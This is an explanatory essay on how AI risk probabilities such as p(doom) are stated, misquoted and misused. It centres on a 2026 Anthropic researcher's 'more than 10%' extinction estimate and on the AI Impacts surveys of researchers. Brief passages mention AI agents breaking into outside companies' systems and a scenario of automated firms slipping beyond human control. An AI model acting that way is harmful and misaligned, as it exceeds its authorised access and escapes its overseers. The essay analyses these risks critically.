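# How to publish AI risk probabilities that others may misuse

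## What a risk probability means and how it gets misused

A risk probability is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a harmful event will happen. For AI, these events range from a costly accident to human extinction. AI companies, academic researchers, survey organisers and professional forecasters all publish such estimates. The best-known estimates are of p(doom), a nickname for someone's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

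A risk probability is of little use to readers unless they know what event it refers to, by what date, under what conditions, and who estimated it and how. These details take up more space than the number, and people who repeat the number often leave them out. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic posted that the chance of AI killing all humans was more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which removes about six of the ten years. The change didn't affect the argument, since Shendruk thinks the figure is worthless with any deadline. It looks like an ordinary mistake, and such mistakes probably account for much of what goes wrong when people repeat these numbers.

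The event a probability refers to can change as easily as its date. Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Many experts give no timeframe, according to Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A short label can state the event, the period and any condition. A chart that Scribner reproduces, from a survey of experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, gives a 21.5 percent likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, from 2025 to 2030, under the current business path. That last phrase makes the figure a conditional probability, the probability of an event given that a stated condition holds. If companies or governments change course, the 21.5 percent no longer applies.

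### Five kinds of number

The same percent sign can stand in front of the public for five quite different products.

A subjective probability is a measure of how strongly a person believes something will happen. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. These estimates may reflect a lot of thought, but they don't come from a calculation that anyone else could rerun.

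A survey median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. By Shendruk's account, specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, the highest of any group, but individual answers in nearly every group ran from 0 to about 75 percent. The median doesn't show that spread. It also differs from a mean. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 90 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is nearly 24 percent. Grey and Segerie cite a mean of 14.4 percent from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so a reader cannot compare it with the 4.75 percent median and conclude that opinion has shifted.

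A model-based forecast comes from a statistical procedure fitted to past data. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives, as its founder recounts in Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. Rival forecasts ranged from 84 to 96 percent, so the choice of model mattered. Unlike a gut feeling, this kind of number comes from a procedure that outsiders can inspect if its makers publish it. Ebanks, Katz and King, in *ElectIt*, release the data and methods behind their congressional forecasts so that others can inspect them.

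A measurement with a confidence interval describes something researchers have already observed, and the interval shows how far sampling error could move the measured value. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Britain randomly assigned more than 6,000 hospital patients to standard care, either alone or with the steroid dexamethasone. Among patients on ventilators, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in the daily risk of death ran from 19 to 49 percent. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who uses the trial as an example in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), points out that the calculation treats patients as independent, although people in the same hospital share staff and routines. An interval understates the uncertainty when its assumptions fail, though the effect in this trial was strong enough that the failure hardly mattered.

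Finally, a scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, without claiming that the assumptions are likely. Grey and Segerie retell one, the "Production Web", in which automated companies learn to prefer suppliers who reply in seconds, drop the human-run suppliers who take hours, and end up in an economy that no person can steer. The scenario has no probability attached, but it makes people think about the mechanism, which a good forecast can fail to do. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes an example from the planner Kees van der Heijden, in which a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles.

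The distinction between a scenario and a forecast is not always clear. Grey and Segerie list *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about a race to superintelligence, under scenarios but call it a forecast in the text. Readers will often take a date or a sum of money in such a story as a prediction, whatever the writers intended.

### Which numbers anyone can check

People can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, on about 20 percent of the days with a 20 percent forecast, and so on for every value the forecaster uses. Nobody can check a single 70 percent forecast against the true probability, because there is no "probability-ometer", in Spiegelhalter's phrase, and people can observe only whether it rained.

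The check requires many forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million rain probabilities with what fell at 734 American weather stations over two years. In the colder half of the year, the National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day averaged 20.1 percent, and rain or snow fell in 21.8 percent of cases. Agreement between those two averages is the weakest form of calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), calls it a minimal "sanity check" and says that forecasters who fail it are doing something wrong by their own standards. A stricter test sorts the forecasts into bands and compares each band with how often it rained. In a small worked example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a forecaster gave a chance of between 40 and 49 percent on 15 occasions and it rained on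 8 of them, or 53 percent, so those forecasts were somewhat low. A forecaster who gives the local average chance of rain every day will pass even the stricter test, but those forecasts won't help anyone choose a dry day.

Checking probabilities against outcomes gets harder as events get rarer, long before it becomes impossible. In *Radar Maxima* (2025), a test of heavy-rain forecasts, a year of data supported only limited conclusions about rain of five millimetres an hour, and weaker ones about heavier rain. A congressional election supplies hundreds of races at once, and Ebanks and colleagues tell readers to judge their model on all of them together. Candidates given a 10 percent chance should win about a tenth of the time, and if the model's favourites always win, its probabilities are too cautious. Presidential forecasts are harder to check because those elections happen only every four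 years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a forecaster who calls three elections in four correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Counting the 50 states separately does not solve the problem, because forecasting errors in different states tend to go the same way in the same year.

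Human extinction has no past cases against which to check a forecast. The usual remedy for vague predictions is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would do little to show which forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and humanity survives past that date. The first had given survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

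One way around this is to forecast smaller disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and check how accurate the forecasts were. Harford describes such a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. It should produce a real track record, but we would have to assume that skill at forecasting small disasters carries over to an unprecedented one. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill carries over even from congressional races to presidential ones, which are much more alike.

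The 10 percent in a rain forecast also differs from the 10 percent in a p(doom) in the kind of doubt it expresses. Before a coin toss, the doubt about heads comes from randomness. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the doubt is only lack of knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. People say "50 percent" in both situations. Much of the doubt about extinction from AI is of the second kind, because nobody yet knows how hard advanced systems will be to control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the resulting misunderstanding. Inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while everyone else hears it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing.

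Shendruk concludes that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". This is fair insofar as p(doom) estimates have no track record, but it separates hunches from real probabilities too sharply. On Spiegelhalter's account, every practical probability rests on somebody's judgement, including a rain forecast. Rain forecasters' judgement has been checked against the weather many thousands of times, while extinction forecasters' judgement has not yet been checked against any outcome. That is a reason to trust a p(doom) less than a rain forecast, but it does not by itself show that the person had no grounds for it.

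### What happens to a number after publication

This invented example illustrates all four things that can happen after a laboratory publishes a risk probability. The laboratory writes, "We see a 3 percent chance that our model causes a billion-dollar loss by 2030 if we release it without safeguards, and a 0.2 percent chance if we release it with them."

Selective citation means quoting one true figure from a publication and omitting others that would change the reader's conclusion. A campaign group prints "3 percent without safeguards" on a leaflet and leaves out the 0.2 percent. (The laboratory's sales staff could just as well print only the 0.2.)

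Distortion means repeating a figure with its event, deadline, condition or source changed. A newspaper might do this with the headline "Lab sees 3 percent risk of AI disaster". People can distort a figure without hostility and without getting a digit wrong. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to appraise a CIA plan to invade Cuba, and they gave it a 30 percent chance of success. In the report that reached Kennedy, Spiegelhalter recounts, this became "a fair chance". The invasion at the Bay of Pigs went ahead and failed.

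Gaming means getting a published measure or forecast to come out the way one wants without changing the thing it is supposed to track. For example, a laboratory could settle a $1.2 billion claim as two claims of $600 million so that its records show no billion-dollar loss. People could then quote those records accurately without knowing that such a loss had occurred.

Adversarial use means quoting a figure accurately against the interests of whoever published it. For example, a customer who lost money might quote the laboratory's whole sentence in court, including the part about safeguards, to show that the laboratory knew of the danger.

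Careful wording can reduce selective citation and distortion. A publisher can put the deadline and the condition in the same sentence as the number, or print related figures only together. This doesn't stop a customer from quoting the estimate accurately and in full in court, and clearer wording may even make that easier. That use may also be legitimate, because a court deciding whether a company foresaw a harm has good reason to want the company's own estimate, and one purpose of publishing risk estimates is to let people hold publishers to their words. A laboratory that dislikes the prospect can act on its estimate or publish less, but publishing less has disadvantages for everyone else.

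### Who has an interest

Several groups can have reasons to want a risk figure to be higher or lower. Campaigners and politicians need numbers that justify a pause or a ban. Axios mentions Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening a briefing for senators as the p(doom) figures spread. Investors may read a risk estimate as a sign of coming regulation or of a powerful product. Litigants look for proof of what a company knew. Journalists need a story, and a percentage makes a better headline than the conditions attached to it.

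Companies are on the list both as targets and as publishers. The Anthropic researcher's post came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, and according to Axios, many people took it for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Axios disagreed with both readings, since leading figures in the field had voiced similar estimates for years. But the suspicion is reasonable in general, because publishers of forecasts have long chosen which of their numbers to show. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster with mediocre methods who prospered by heavily advertising the predictions that came true. Morris's review of the 2026 election forecasts ranks the site's own model second overall and invites the reader to subscribe. This doesn't make the published figures wrong, but it is a reason to look up the ones the publisher left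 out.

For any published number, it helps to start by comparing its original wording and date with how other people reported it. Next is the publisher's response, which may be a correction, a longer explanation, silence or a decision to stop publishing. Last are the events that followed, such as a new law, a court filing, a fall in a share price or a change in the report's next edition. These need the most care, because a law that passes after a misquotation may already have had enough votes to pass.

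## The "more than 10%" statement of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. Coxon, 27, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, and he said this could happen "by the end of the decade".

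Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply. He agreed with Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans ..." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

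He called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, and did not explain how AI might wipe people out. He was worried instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

The two statements are less alike than they seem. Coxon described what a group of people believe "could" happen, with a deadline about four years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, said it was his own, and allowed ten years, until September 2036. Both statements describe the same event and use the word "decade", and the shared word probably explains much of what happened next.

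### How the two statements merged

Reporters were mixing up Hubinger's and Coxon's statements by the following day. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) did the same inside quotation marks, although the article itself has Coxon's real words. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) instead gave Coxon a probability he never stated. Chen's summary points attribute each statement to the right man, so the error seems to have come in when somebody combined the two statements in one headline. Shendruk's change from "within the next decade" to "by 2030", described earlier, is a similar error.

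Coverage also changed smaller parts of Hubinger's wording. Chen quoted his phrase as "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", leaving out his "yet". In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) changed "more than 10" to 10 and said the danger applied "without proper safeguards". That condition, which was not in Hubinger's post, matters most because it makes the figure a conditional probability. If the risk is 10 percent without safeguards, the overall risk must be lower, since somebody might build them.

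If the risk is spread evenly, a 10 percent chance over ten years implies about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030, so attaching the wrong deadline more than doubles the number. The conversion requires an assumption about how the risk spreads over the years. The simplest is a constant hazard, meaning the same chance *h* of the event in every year that it has not already happened. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − *h*)^10, and setting this equal to 0.9 gives an *h* of about 1.05 percent. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after the date of the post, and 1 − 0.9^0.43 is about 0.044.

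Conversely, an estimate of 10 percent by the end of 2030 would imply nearly 22 percent by September 2036 if the yearly hazard stayed constant. Either way, the misquotation more than doubles the estimate.

Hubinger probably doesn't assume that the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, though, since he thinks today's models pose little risk. If the hazard is zero until the start of 2029 and constant from then on, the probability by the end of 2030 falls to about 2.7 percent. But he may expect self-improving systems soon, and think that the danger will either strike or pass quickly. In that case most of his 10 percent falls before 2031, and "by 2030" was nearly right by accident. His agreement with Coxon, whose deadline was the end of the decade, is slight evidence for this. Also, "more than 10" is only a lower limit. Only Hubinger can convert his ten-year figure into one for 2030, which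 is a good reason to quote it with its original period.

### Whose view it was

Hubinger wrote "we" in one sentence and "I personally" in the next. The "we" could mean Anthropic, its staff, or AI researchers in general. The last reading fits best because Coxon had written about "the people building AI", but the post is ambiguous. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, took it to mean the company's staff. The summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says Hubinger warned that "his company believes" AI could kill everyone within a decade. This moves the time limit from the "I" sentence to the "we" sentence and presents his personal estimate as the company's position.

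Some other articles went further. The headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, is fair, but the title in the page's code begins "Senior Anthropic official admits", which suggests that the company had been hiding an official position. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented employees' fear as a threat by their employer. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called Hubinger a "serving executive" but also told readers that the estimate was personal. The technology site tbreak was the most careful, telling readers that the warning rested on personal assessments and that it had found no technical forecast from Anthropic with the same probability.

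Samuel Marks, a colleague who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, handled the problem better. He opened his post with a bracketed note that he was writing "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of my employer". He then wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. This is a third event and a third deadline, and he gave no number. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* kept the disclaimer. Axios quoted the same post without it. One disclaimer, kept by one outlet and dropped by another, is weak evidence that disclaimers work, but it took only a line to write.

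A disclaimer can only do so much here. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most people without a technical background, including journalists, hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and assume it is an expert estimate. Gold is right about that. Reporters repeated Hubinger's number because of his job, and writing "I personally" could not prevent it. But his job is still relevant, because someone who runs alignment research at a leading laboratory knows things about how that research is going that outsiders don't. The statement "we do not yet have a plan" was arguably the more informative half of the post, because it described the state of his own field, where he has direct evidence.

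### Other people's numbers

Many p(doom) figures were in circulation, and Hubinger's was far from the highest. The table gives the best-known ones as journalists and bloggers report them. Two come from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026).

| Person | Figure | Event and deadline, as reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans, within ten years | Axios |
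| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction; no deadline | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly"; no deadline | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | around 20% | p(doom), undefined; no deadline | Scribner |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50% | "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | Alexander |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | about 80% | AI kills everyone; no deadline | Alexander |
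| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | more than 80% | p(doom) as extinction; no deadline | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | more than 95% | p(doom) as extinction; no deadline | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom), undefined; no deadline | Scribner |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | more than 0% | p(doom) as extinction; no deadline | Shendruk |

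Ranking these people by pessimism would be a mistake, because their estimates cover different outcomes and conditions. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes in which most people live. Christiano's 50 percent depends on human-level AI arriving and has no timeframe. The day after Hubinger's post, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die", which stops short of extinction. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that estimating annihilation is useless, but gives Hubinger credit for at least naming a clear event. Hubinger's post names its event more clearly than nearly every other entry in the table, and it is the only entry with a date.

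Not everyone who gives a number defends it as a measurement. In the CNN interview where Hinton spoke of gut feeling, he also called such an estimate "a wild guess". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that after Hubinger's post Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent "seems a not unreasonable estimate". These remarks are compatible, since an informed person can find a guess sensible without having calculated it. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, also calls any guess a wild one, yet says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Lambert calls the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. Both are making probability judgements without giving a percentage, and if the probability were completely unknowable, we couldn't know that it is tiny either.

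### Politicians, generals and investors

Members of Congress responded within about two days. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". President Trump said that Thursday that he had no such concerns. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop.

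In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. His letter to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD mentioned both fears of "the end of humanity" and claims of "marketing hype", and concluded that "either way, governments must now step in". None of these politicians mentions the 10 percent figure in the remarks that Reuters and City AM quote, and probably none would have acted differently had Hubinger written 3 percent or 30 percent.

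It is also hard to say how much the posts changed. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. AI agents had recently broken into outside companies' systems, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support ways of pacing development. But the size of the audience was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views in a few days, with a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg explains the difference by arguing that the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and that beliefs can spread in a cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep encountering it. Since a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one,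 the difference in views is no reason to think Coxon more or less reliable than Leike.

Campaigners can also use a personal estimate against the person who gave it. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the term, describes a routine in which someone asks an opponent for a p(doom). If the answer is very low, the asker laughs. If it is something like 5 percent, the asker demands to know how the opponent can justify gambling with everyone's lives, and then treats anyone who won't support a research ban as a monster. The essay's counterexample is a person in 1900 who puts 20 percent on disaster from the greenhouse effect and still doesn't want to ban industrial machinery. This is a good counterexample, but it shows only that a probability doesn't settle a policy. The decision also depends on what people would lose under the ban, what it would prevent and whether other countries would follow.

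Readers asked why people in Hubinger's profession still work at AI developers if they believe the risk is that high. Marks wrote in his post that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. He said he stays because he hopes safety research will lower the odds. Coxon had the same information and left, so a 10 percent estimate alone could not settle whether to stay.

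### The marketing charge

Alexander separates several versions of the suspicion that talk of extinction is fear marketing, in this case for Anthropic's share sale. In one, companies boast about danger because an AI that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to do office work. In another, extinction takes up press coverage that might otherwise go to plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the government decides that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with the technology and shuts out everyone else.

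Alexander calls all of these "clearly false". He begins with people who have no company to promote. More than half of the AI researchers in a large 2024 survey, mostly academics, gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Hinton left Google before he campaigned on the subject, and Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Alexander then shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, dates the worry among researchers to the mid-2000s. Last, Alexander argues that these would be incredibly dumb as corporate plots.

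This is strong evidence against the idea that somebody invented the fear to sell shares, since people are unlikely to do that thirteen years before a stock market launch, when the company doesn't yet exist. It is weaker evidence against the milder charge that companies choose when to talk about a sincere belief and benefit from doing so. A founder can have worried since 2013 and still notice that the worry makes the product sound powerful. So "clearly false" is too strong for the milder versions of the charge.

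The September posts allow a more direct test of whether the warnings were marketing. Coxon told Axios that he had "nothing to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he left after four months and employees need six before their shares vest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI. A sceptic could see a financial motive in that, but his post accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly, which is an odd way to raise its share price. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so Coxon's sacrifice shows nothing about his motives. But a company planning an advertisement would hardly have its head of alignment write that it has no plan for controlling its future product, and The Information judged that the episode might complicate the share sale.

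According to Lambert, there was some coordination. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also alerted AI safety groups. But this looks like a campaign by a critic of the companies, and Lambert sees no conspiracy in it. He thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

The dispute over whether the statement was marketing tends to draw attention away from whether it was accurate. Alexander largely shows that Hubinger meant it, but his sincerity doesn't make the 10 percent figure more likely to be right. Lambert believes Coxon is sincere, but also that the atmosphere inside the leading laboratories distorts people's forecasts. He grants that many of them have repeatedly been right about AI progress, and more so than he was, but does not think this makes them right about what comes next. Marks remarks that senior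 staff tend to be more worried. This may be because they know more, or because the people who joined early, and so became senior, joined because they already held these views.

### What Anthropic said, and what it could have said

Anthropic replied through a spokesperson, who told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and to its policy on when to slow down. It also said that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. In that statement, Anthropic neither endorsed nor rejected the 10 percent figure, and it gave no figure of its own. Hubinger seems not to have publicly explained how he reached the number or corrected the reports that changed its date to 2030.

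Forbidding personal estimates would be a mistake for a company in this position, as well as bad for outsiders. Coxon alleged that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. A ban would widen any gap between what employees say publicly and privately, and leave resignation as the only way to speak openly. It would also make employees' silence useless as evidence, since nobody could tell whether they were unworried or forbidden to speak.

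A better rule would let staff publish but ask them to add a few words saying whom they speak for and giving a calendar date. If Hubinger had written "Speaking for myself and not for Anthropic, I think there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036", the claim would have been just as alarming. Someone could still have misquoted it, but a calendar date is much harder to confuse with "by the end of the decade", and the statement would no longer have said "we".

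The company, for its part, should answer the question that the employee's post raises. Anthropic could have said that the estimate was Hubinger's and explained why the company had no official figure. That answer invites a harder question, which is how the company can have no view when its head of alignment science thinks there is a one in ten chance of killing everyone. But people were already asking that, and the question is fair. If the company thinks that no defensible number exists, it can say so and point to what it does measure. If its managers privately use a number when they decide what to release, it should be prepared to explain why the public can't see it.

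Somebody should also correct the errors on the first day, when most of these appeared. A one-line post from Hubinger ("ten years, not 2030, and my view, not Anthropic's") would have taken almost no effort. It might not have reached many of the people who saw the headlines, but later writers could have checked their accounts against it.

Opponents can use even a well-worded statement against the company. In November 2026, nonprofits suing to halt the most advanced AI development cited company leaders' warnings, according to *Claims Journal*. A line saying that a post is written in a personal capacity makes clear that the post, unlike the risk section of a share prospectus, does not speak for the company. But a lawyer can still ask what the company's managers did after the person in charge of the problem said publicly how bad he thought it was.

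## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on extinction from AI

Hubinger's figure was one person's estimate. Researchers have used surveys and forecasting tournaments to find out what a whole field thinks. Surveys collect separate answers from many people, while in tournaments a smaller group makes estimates, argues about them and revises them, usually for prize money. Most readers see only one or two headline numbers from either, and the same answers can support opposite headlines.

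### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The team invited everyone they could find who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for taking part. About 18,500 people received the invitation, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

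Nearly every respondent was asked about extinction twice. First, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three versions differed only in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the share of high answers for each wording in the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025 under the same title.

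| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: "future AI advances"; no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Cause: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"; no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Cause: "future AI advances"; "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

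People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median and a higher mean than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. That is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but the versions were randomly allocated, so the groups should have held much the same opinions. Naming the mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

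The "extremely bad" question surprisingly has the lowest mean of the four. It covers a vaguer outcome and assumes that very powerful AI exists, both of which should, if anything, raise the answers. Respondents to this question had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which probably discouraged large round answers like 50 percent.

### One set of answers, opposite headlines

Asked about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad within a hundred years, 41 percent of researchers put it at 10 percent or more. The other 59 percent put it below 10 percent, and the median answer was 5 percent. Campaigners will tend to quote the first figure and investors the other two, and neither will be misquoting the survey.

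The mean answer to this question, 14.4 percent, is much higher than the median, 5 percent, because the high answers pull up the mean but not the median. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is 19.9 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of the respondents gave 19.9 percent or more, while half gave 5 percent or less.

The median suits a reader who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks. The mean suits one who thinks that any of the respondents might be right and can't tell which, because the overall probability is then the average of theirs. However, a few people who type 90 without much thought can raise the mean noticeably. Grey and Segerie quote only the mean and call it "extinction risk", though it also covers disempowerment.

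A hopeful headline can mislead too. Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

News coverage in early 2024 mostly cited the 5 percent figure but misdescribed it. Gizmodo reported a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity, but the median for loss of control was 10 percent. IFLScience called the 5 percent a mean, but the mean for that question was about three times as high.

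### "Half of AI researchers"

The most widely repeated claim from these surveys is that half of AI researchers give at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. It may come from either of two results in the 2022 survey. In one, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10 percent or more. In the other, the median answer to a question about loss of control was 10 percent, which means that at least half the people who got that question answered 10 or more. Only 162 people answered it, all of them from two conferences, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

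In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48 percent of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In the 2023 survey, which had a much larger sample, that share fell to 38 percent. The share was 51 percent when the question asked about human extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control of AI. The often-repeated claim that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more was therefore strictly true in 2023 for only one of the four wordings.

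Alexander reports that over half of the 2024 survey's 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. To his credit, he quotes the full description of the outcome, but he doesn't mention which cause or deadline the question named. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance varied from 41 to 51 percent depending on that wording.

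Alexander also guesses that current numbers would be higher. He may well be right, since the 2024 answers came out only in September 2026, after two years of very fast progress. But the median for extremely bad outcomes did not rise in the earlier surveys, staying at 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The short version of the sentence replaces a phrase that also covers permanent disempowerment with "extinction", and the roughly 15 percent who answered with "AI researchers". It also omits that the median is usually 5 percent and that the question may have had no deadline. Omitting disempowerment matters most. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, that there is some evidence the fraction is low, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

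Grace and colleagues also got the threshold wrong in one passage, writing that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. Their abstract and chart have at least 10 percent, which must be right, because the median answer on loss of control couldn't have been 10 if more than half had answered above 10. The error remained in the journal version, and IFLScience quoted it word for word. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many respondents probably typed exactly 10, and "more than 10" wrongly includes them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) changes the event as well as the threshold, reporting that roughly 40 percent gave more than 10 percent to "catastrophic outcomes".

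### How the surveyors answered their critics

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects the main objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. He particularly objected that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

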